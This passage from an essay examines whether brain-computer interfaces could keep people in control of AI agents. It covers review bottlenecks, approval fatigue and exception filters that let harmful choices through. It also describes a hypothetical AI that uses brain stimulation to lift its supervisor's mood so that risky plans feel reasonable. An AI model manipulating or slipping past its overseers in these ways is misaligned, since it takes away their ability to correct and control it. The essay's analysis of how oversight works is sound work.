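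The comparison shows that a faster connection isn't enough to produce human intelligence, but new channels could still help a brain that is already human. Writing, for example, greatly increased what people could work out, although their brains had changed little. Neither Bostrom's point about input nor Serruya's argument counts against artificial cortex. Serruya himself favours something similar, a second system with the brain's basic types of circuit that would develop alongside the brain over time.

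Serruya is sceptical of growing the extra tissue in a dish as a shortcut. In current demonstrations, a computer turns information into electrical stimulation, living cells respond, and another program interprets the response. He says most of the learning takes place in that second program. The cultured neurons therefore don't yet function as extra cortex, and claims about their low energy use often leave out the computers connected to them.

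Jiang objects that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else wouldn't make them a pianist, because the pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. Riding a bicycle also depends on balance, posture and how a particular bicycle responds. Learning a skill brings all of these into a stable relationship, and an implant can reproduce only the part in the brain. Better feedback might shorten the practice, but it wouldn't remove the need for it.

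An exocortex that developed alongside its user would avoid this problem by learning as they practised. The objection does count against Sotala and Valpola's further idea of copying skills from one exocortex to another, at least for skills that involve the body. It has little bearing on knowledge of contract law or chemistry, and Jiang explicitly leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into the brain.

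Speed remains a problem even if all of these objections fail. Serruya notes that the electrical properties of neurons limit them to between 100 and 200 responses per second. An exocortex made of fast electronics would have to wait for the biological part whenever the two needed to agree. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) writes that to match the speed of machines in the long run, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain one at a time. Such a replacement would no longer be an interface between a person and an AI.

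### Whether a mind has to be inside the head

Chalmers also helped develop the main argument that people can merge with technology without an implant. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, he and the philosopher Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga remembers the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then so did Otto before he opened the notebook. They concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

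Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he relies on it constantly, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically, and accepted them as true when he wrote them down. They were unsure whether the last condition was necessary, but they didn't think every useful object qualifies. An AI assistant on a phone meets some of these conditions better than others.

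| Condition | Otto's notebook | AI assistant on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He consults it whenever it is relevant | Met by heavy users, until the battery or connection fails |
| Easy access | He turns to the page | Met for a saved address, but less so for a question that needs a long prompt |
| Automatic trust | He believes it as he would a memory | Often met, although the assistant makes mistakes |
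| Earlier acceptance | He wrote the entry himself | Met for saved notes, but not for new answers |

A calendar or a list of saved addresses on the phone meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions about as well as the notebook does. The assistant's new answers don't, unless the condition of earlier acceptance is dropped. Without that condition, an address the assistant had made up would count as one of the user's own beliefs as soon as the user was ready to trust it. The condition of automatic trust is also awkward, because careless users meet it more easily than careful ones. Someone who sensibly checks the assistant's answers is treating it as an adviser.

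*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) suggests a category between the two. A writer who accepts an AI system's ending to a sentence didn't fully intend those words beforehand, but the words aren't stored information like Otto's address either. The paper describes the result as a possible hybrid of human and AI. This seems to describe writing with a chatbot better than saying the chatbot has become part of the writer's mind.

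Clark developed the wider argument in his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs*. People who wear a watch will say they know the time before they have looked at it, which he took as a sign that human brains readily build tools into their thinking. He held that how smoothly a person and a tool work together matters more than whether the tool is under the skin. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he applies the idea to current AI systems and argues that building hybrid ways of thinking is part of human nature. But after more than 30 years of work on what makes a technology enhance the mind, he told Dropbox that the basic principles were "remarkably elusive".

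The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole argument. They object that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it, just as a pen affects a signature without being part of the hand. For people who want to keep up with AI, this dispute matters less than what a person and a tool can do together. Whether we call a phone part of its owner's mind doesn't change how well the owner can compare 28 pairs of clauses, or how much the phone helps.

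The conditions are more useful as a test of implants. An exocortex would easily meet the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic trust, particularly if its user couldn't tell which thoughts came from it. But a conclusion that the device generated by itself would fail the condition of earlier acceptance, as a chatbot's answer does, even if the device were inside the skull. The manufacturer might also replace the software overnight, as AI companies already do with their assistants, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it.

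## Whether a coupled human would stay in the loop

People are in the loop if they can notice what an AI system is doing, understand it and change it before the result becomes final. The hope that a better interface would keep them there depends on four premises:

1. The speed at which people communicate with AI limits how well they can control it.
2. A new interface would raise that speed enough to keep them in control.
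3. Enough people would have the interface before AI outran them.
4. The interface wouldn't give the machine more influence over people than people gained over the machine.

Musk's tree comparison supports only the first premise. The argument needs all four.

### Alignment by integration

The best recent version of the argument is in Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026). Pugnet begins with "the bandwidth problem", which is that AI keeps getting more capable while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it doesn't keep up, and they still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks.

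He sees two ways to keep AI aligned with people. Alignment-by-control constrains the machine from outside, and alignment-by-integration couples human values and intentions to the machine directly. He expects control to work for the next few years but thinks only integration will last. People therefore have a limited time to set the terms of their integration with AI, before it becomes too powerful to steer.

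In this plan, brain-computer interfaces allow more information to pass between mind and machine, give engineers the brain as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, and supply data from which AI could learn what people intend and value.

The last use is the most interesting because it could work even if people never communicate any faster. AI systems now learn about human values mainly from what people write and how they rate answers, and both can mislead. Someone may highly rate an answer that flatters them or that they haven't understood. If a sensor picked up their confusion, the AI could explain again instead of learning that the answer was good. Zander Labs' *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025) describes a platform intended to train AI on such mental states, using interfaces that monitor brain activity without the user having to send anything.

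There is little evidence yet that AI systems can learn values from brain data. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) maps the brain's responses to individual words and uses the map to read and steer the internal states of language models. But a person's brain response to the word "honesty" doesn't show whether that person would act honestly. Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes a 2026 project that uses a brain-decoding model to measure how far AI systems are from human visual imagination, which is also far removed from values.

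The main problem is that people don't always approve of what they want, and better recordings wouldn't solve it. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave cigarettes and still want an AI assistant to refuse to order them. An AI that learned from the craving would order them. To refuse, it would need information about the decision to quit, which the smoker could give in one sentence.

People also disagree, so someone would have to decide whose brain data counted. And an AI could predict what people value without acting on it, much as a con artist knows what his victims care about. The same data could make an AI better at manipulating people, which would undermine the fourth premise.

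The blueprint argument is weaker still. People with ordinary human brains have started wars and run frauds.

### One supervisor and a thousand agents

Suppose one person supervises 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent faces a yes-or-no choice every ten seconds, such as whether to delete a file or accept a price. If yes and no are equally likely, each choice carries one bit, so the 100 choices per second add up to 100 bits per second. Even with a faster link, a person who can use 10 bits per second could settle only a tenth of these choices, with a tenth of a second for each and no time to think.

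The number of agents is realistic. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, manages from a few hundred to tens of thousands of agents, according to *The Man Behind Anthropic’s Claude Code Hasn’t Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026).

| Arrangement | Choices reaching the person per second | Share they can answer | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, 10 bits per second | 100 | 10% | 0.1 seconds |
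| 1,000 agents, 100 bits per second | 100 | All | 0.01 seconds |
| 10,000 agents, 100 bits per second | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 seconds |
| 1,000 agents, with one choice in 1,000 sent for review | 0.1 | All | 10 seconds |

If an interface somehow let the person use 100 bits per second, they could answer every question but would have only a hundredth of a second for each. Adding 9,000 agents would then cancel that gain, and copying agents is much easier than speeding up people.

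Sending the answers also takes much less time than reading the explanations. If a person needs a 25-word explanation to make each choice properly, reading it at 238 words per minute takes about 6.3 seconds. Keeping up with 1,000 agents would then take 630 people, even if nobody stopped to think. If each reader then spent half a second clicking "yes" or "no", an implant that removed the click would save only about 7% of their time.

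The bit rate can also make the job look easier than it is, because it measures only the information needed to report a decision, and reaching the decision can take far more work. If the right answer is yes 99% of the time, each choice carries only about 0.08 bits, and all the answers together come to about 8 bits per second. A person could manage that by saying yes to everything except the bad choices, but they would have to check every choice to find the bad ones.

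People have much more influence when they set goals. A rule such as "Never pay a new supplier more than £500 without asking me" takes about four seconds to say and carries roughly 55 bits, but it applies to every payment among the 2.88 million choices the agents make in an eight-hour day. The supervisor still depends on the agents to obey the rule and to interpret it sensibly, for example when an old supplier changes its name.

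The supervisor could also review only exceptions. If one choice in 1,000 reaches them, they have ten seconds for each, enough to read the explanation and think briefly. That is still 2,880 decisions a day, and a filter has to pick them. If 300 of the day's choices are harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, 30 will go through unseen, and a faster link between the supervisor and the filter wouldn't reveal them.

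### When AI works faster than people can review

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers there propose code changes, which colleagues normally review before they go in. By April 2026, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

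Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Over the same period, the number of changes more than tripled. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more detailed review in total while leaving far more code unread.

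The reviewers were held back by a lack of time to understand the code, not by communication speed. They can approve a change with one click, so a faster interface would have sped up only the click. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, but the number of changes that reviewer commented on stayed at about three per month.

This doesn't seem to have caused the company immediate problems. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Code can also work well without anyone at the company understanding it, in which case nobody there is in the loop.

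Individual users have the same trouble. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this causes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests. New users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

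Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to CFA UK, so many of them have probably switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. That can be a sensible use of limited attention. But on the most complex work, the agent pauses to check what people want more than twice as often as they interrupt it. How much say they have therefore depends partly on how well the agent recognises when to ask.

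AI also affects what reviewers see. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. A reviewer who relies on the AI's explanation may miss a problem that the explanation leaves out.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI's work will overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They consider approval without comprehension meaningless. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't, and saved little time on average.

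Under one proposal, independent auditors would pick pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't explain a piece of work, its development would stop until they could. This would directly test whether people understand the work, which counting their approvals doesn't do.

In such an audit, someone with Sotala and Valpola's exocortex might be able to explain the work only with the device switched on. The auditors would then have to decide whether the person or the device understood it.

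### Whether people and AI perform better together

Companies have a commercial reason to keep people involved if people and AI together do better than AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

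Combining people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for people with the AI's help. On a bird identification task, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The people checking hotel reviews already had the AI's prediction in front of them, so getting it faster wouldn't have helped them see when it was wrong.

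Most of that research used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Across 420 papers, people with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The results varied widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern is much the same as in the older research.

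In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, and neither analysis establishes cause and effect. Still, both 2026 findings concern how people use the AI's work, and faster communication might do little to improve that.

These studies don't directly test tight coupling, because they didn't compare faster and slower links. They also measured task performance rather than control. A person who vetoes a profitable plan because it would evict families may lower the score in an experiment that counts only profit, even though that veto could be the reason for having a person there. But where AI performs better alone, companies that care mainly about results will be tempted to remove the person, so keeping one there may require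 a rule.

### When a brain signal counts as a decision

To save time, the supervisor of the 1,000 agents could glance at each proposed action while an implant's decoder checked their brain activity for signs of approval or alarm. Jiang objects that a decoded brain state isn't yet a decision. The brain may prepare an action and then cancel it, or activate several words before the person chooses one. A decoder might also detect a preference before it has become a position the person is willing to express.

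Jiang argues that people must select a decoded state, recognise it as theirs and authorise it before it counts as something they have expressed. Law and ordinary life rely on consent and responsibility, so there has to be a point at which someone can say they meant what was expressed. This reasoning doesn't depend on any theory of the self.

Suppose an AI agent asks its human supervisor for permission to pay an invoice. The amount looks normal, and the supervisor's implant detects approval within a third of a second. A second later, the supervisor notices that the account number is wrong. If the system treated the first reaction as consent, the money may already have been sent. Better electrodes would detect that reaction more accurately, but it still wouldn't be a considered decision.

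Prediction can still save some time. A decoder can predict an intended word or correct an error, so the person has fewer selections to make. But Jiang points out that richer recordings also produce more candidate thoughts for the person to confirm.

Fast reactions would be safer to use for pausing the agent than for approving its actions, because a false alarm would cause only a short delay. The supervisor could agree in advance that any sign of alarm pauses the agent, while approving an action would still take a deliberate answer. A sensor on the scalp or skin might be enough to trigger the pause if it could detect alarm reliably.

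*Alignment as Neural Integration*, a forum post, also argues that a link that only transmits information isn't an alignment mechanism, because a person can accept an AI's fluent answers without examining them critically. It calls for a system that keeps a lasting record of the person's values and earlier positions and evaluates the AI's output against them. Such a system could be useful, but it could run on an ordinary computer and show its warnings on a screen.

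### Whether enough people could be linked in time

If the number of people with long-term brain implants started at 200 and doubled every year, it would take 19 years to pass 100 million, a little over 1% of the world's population. Pugnet expects control from outside to last only a few more years.

AI is already taking over some of the work of building AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. Here, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

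Wearables could spread much faster than implants because they don't require surgery. But no wearable has made healthy people communicate many times faster, so wearables don't meet the second premise.

Having the device also wouldn't by itself give someone a say in how AI is developed. A farmer with an implant would have no more power over how an AI company trains its next model than a farmer with a phone. If only the company's managers had implants, they might supervise their systems better, but the billions of people Musk wanted to include would still have no part in deciding how those systems are trained.

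This is a serious problem for the first premise, because control depends on authority as well as speed. A judge can close a factory with a one-sentence order because other people will enforce it. Someone with a very fast implant can't stop an AI system that is free to ignore them. Something has to make the AI wait for the person's answer and obey it, and Pugnet thinks that kind of outside control will eventually fail.

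### Whether the machine would influence the person

Pugnet takes his title from physics, where phase lock occurs when an oscillator matches its rhythm to an external force. The comparison is uncomfortable because if people and AI synchronize, people may end up following the AI, since they are slower.

An AI can influence people through any channel, including an ordinary screen. The two routes differ in how easily people can notice the influence and stop it.

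People wearing a vibrating wristband can feel its signals and know where they come from. They can take it off for a week and see whether their decisions change, and an outside expert can measure what the motors do. This protection is imperfect because Eagleman's experienced users stop noticing the vibrations and simply hear a dog. Suppose a wristband signalled an AI's confidence in its advice, and the manufacturer made the signal slightly stronger for its own products. A practised wearer might come to trust those products more without knowing why.

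Brain stimulation may be able to change a person's judgement without producing a sensation they could recognise as a signal. Some treatments are already intended to change mood. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026) reviews systems that measure brain or body activity and adjust their stimulation in response. Doctors are developing them for conditions including epilepsy and major depression, and researchers are exploring whether they can improve thinking in healthy people. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI-driven systems that read from the brain and write to it will be among AI's most transformative uses within a decade.

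Treatment for depression is meant to improve a patient's mood, but the same effect could be dangerous in someone who has to judge an AI's plans. If the AI could lift the person's mood slightly whenever it proposed something risky, the plan might feel reasonable, and the person might mistake that feeling for their own opinion.

This danger is hypothetical, although *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* warns of "profound risks to human agency" from AI linked to the brain. Some evidence suggests that people can't always tell what comes from a device. The blind woman with an implant in her visual cortex took two months to learn to tell the flashes it produced from her own.

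People's sense that they caused an action can also vary. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) reports an experiment on a paralysed person whose implant restored hand movement. The researchers manipulated the relation between what the person intended and what the hand did. The timing of a brain rhythm just before a movement predicted whether the person felt responsible for it. Feeling in control is therefore not enough to show that a person is in control.

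An implant that only reads from the brain doesn't carry this risk, because it sends nothing in. It can still misrepresent its user if a language model fills in the wrong words, but so can a wristband that reads muscle signals. With either device, the user can check the words before sending them. Stimulation is harder to check because it could affect the judgement the user needs to check it.

Implants are also harder to give up. Removing one requires another operation, which has its own risks. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* lists the loss of functions that users may depend on among the safety problems researchers have reported. Someone who works and talks through an implant can't easily go without it for a month to find out whether it has changed their views. A healthy user could switch off the stimulation more easily, but any changes the brain had made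 in response might remain.

*OUR BCI* (BCI Pioneers Coalition, 2026) sets out recommendations from people who have taken part in implant trials. They cover 13 areas, including informed consent, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial ends. A healthy person who had an implant to keep up with AI would need similar protections, as well as a record of every stimulation and an off switch that the AI couldn't override. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that these interfaces also have many security weaknesses and few good defences.

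### Slowing the AI instead

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a more basic objection in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He suggested that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

This doesn't show that implants would fail, since people sometimes need a drastic remedy for a mistake they have already made. But most of the people who would need the surgery did not decide to build the technology. Designers also choose how fast the machines run, and slowing them down would be much easier than speeding up a brain.

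In the example with 1,000 agents, reading an explanation of every choice would take 630 people. If each agent made a choice every ten minutes instead of every ten seconds, 11 people could do it. If each made one every hour and three quarters, one person could. Delaying every choice that long would make the agents far less useful, so it would make more sense to delay only the choices that are hard to undo, such as large payments or changes to how an AI system is trained. People would still need a reliable way to identify those choices.

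Other proposals would slow AI development as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues mention capability checkpoints, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a plan by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies can use to make AI more capable. Under that plan, companies would also have to wait before using a new model for AI research. The comprehension audits would add a different kind of limit, because work would stop whenever the people responsible couldn't explain it.

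A company that slows its AI development alone may lose ground to its competitors, so governments would probably have to agree on limits and check that companies followed them. Pugnet may be right that such controls won't last. But if implants turn out to be necessary, engineers will need many years to develop them and make them safe for healthy people, so supporters of implants also have a strong reason to want AI slowed down.
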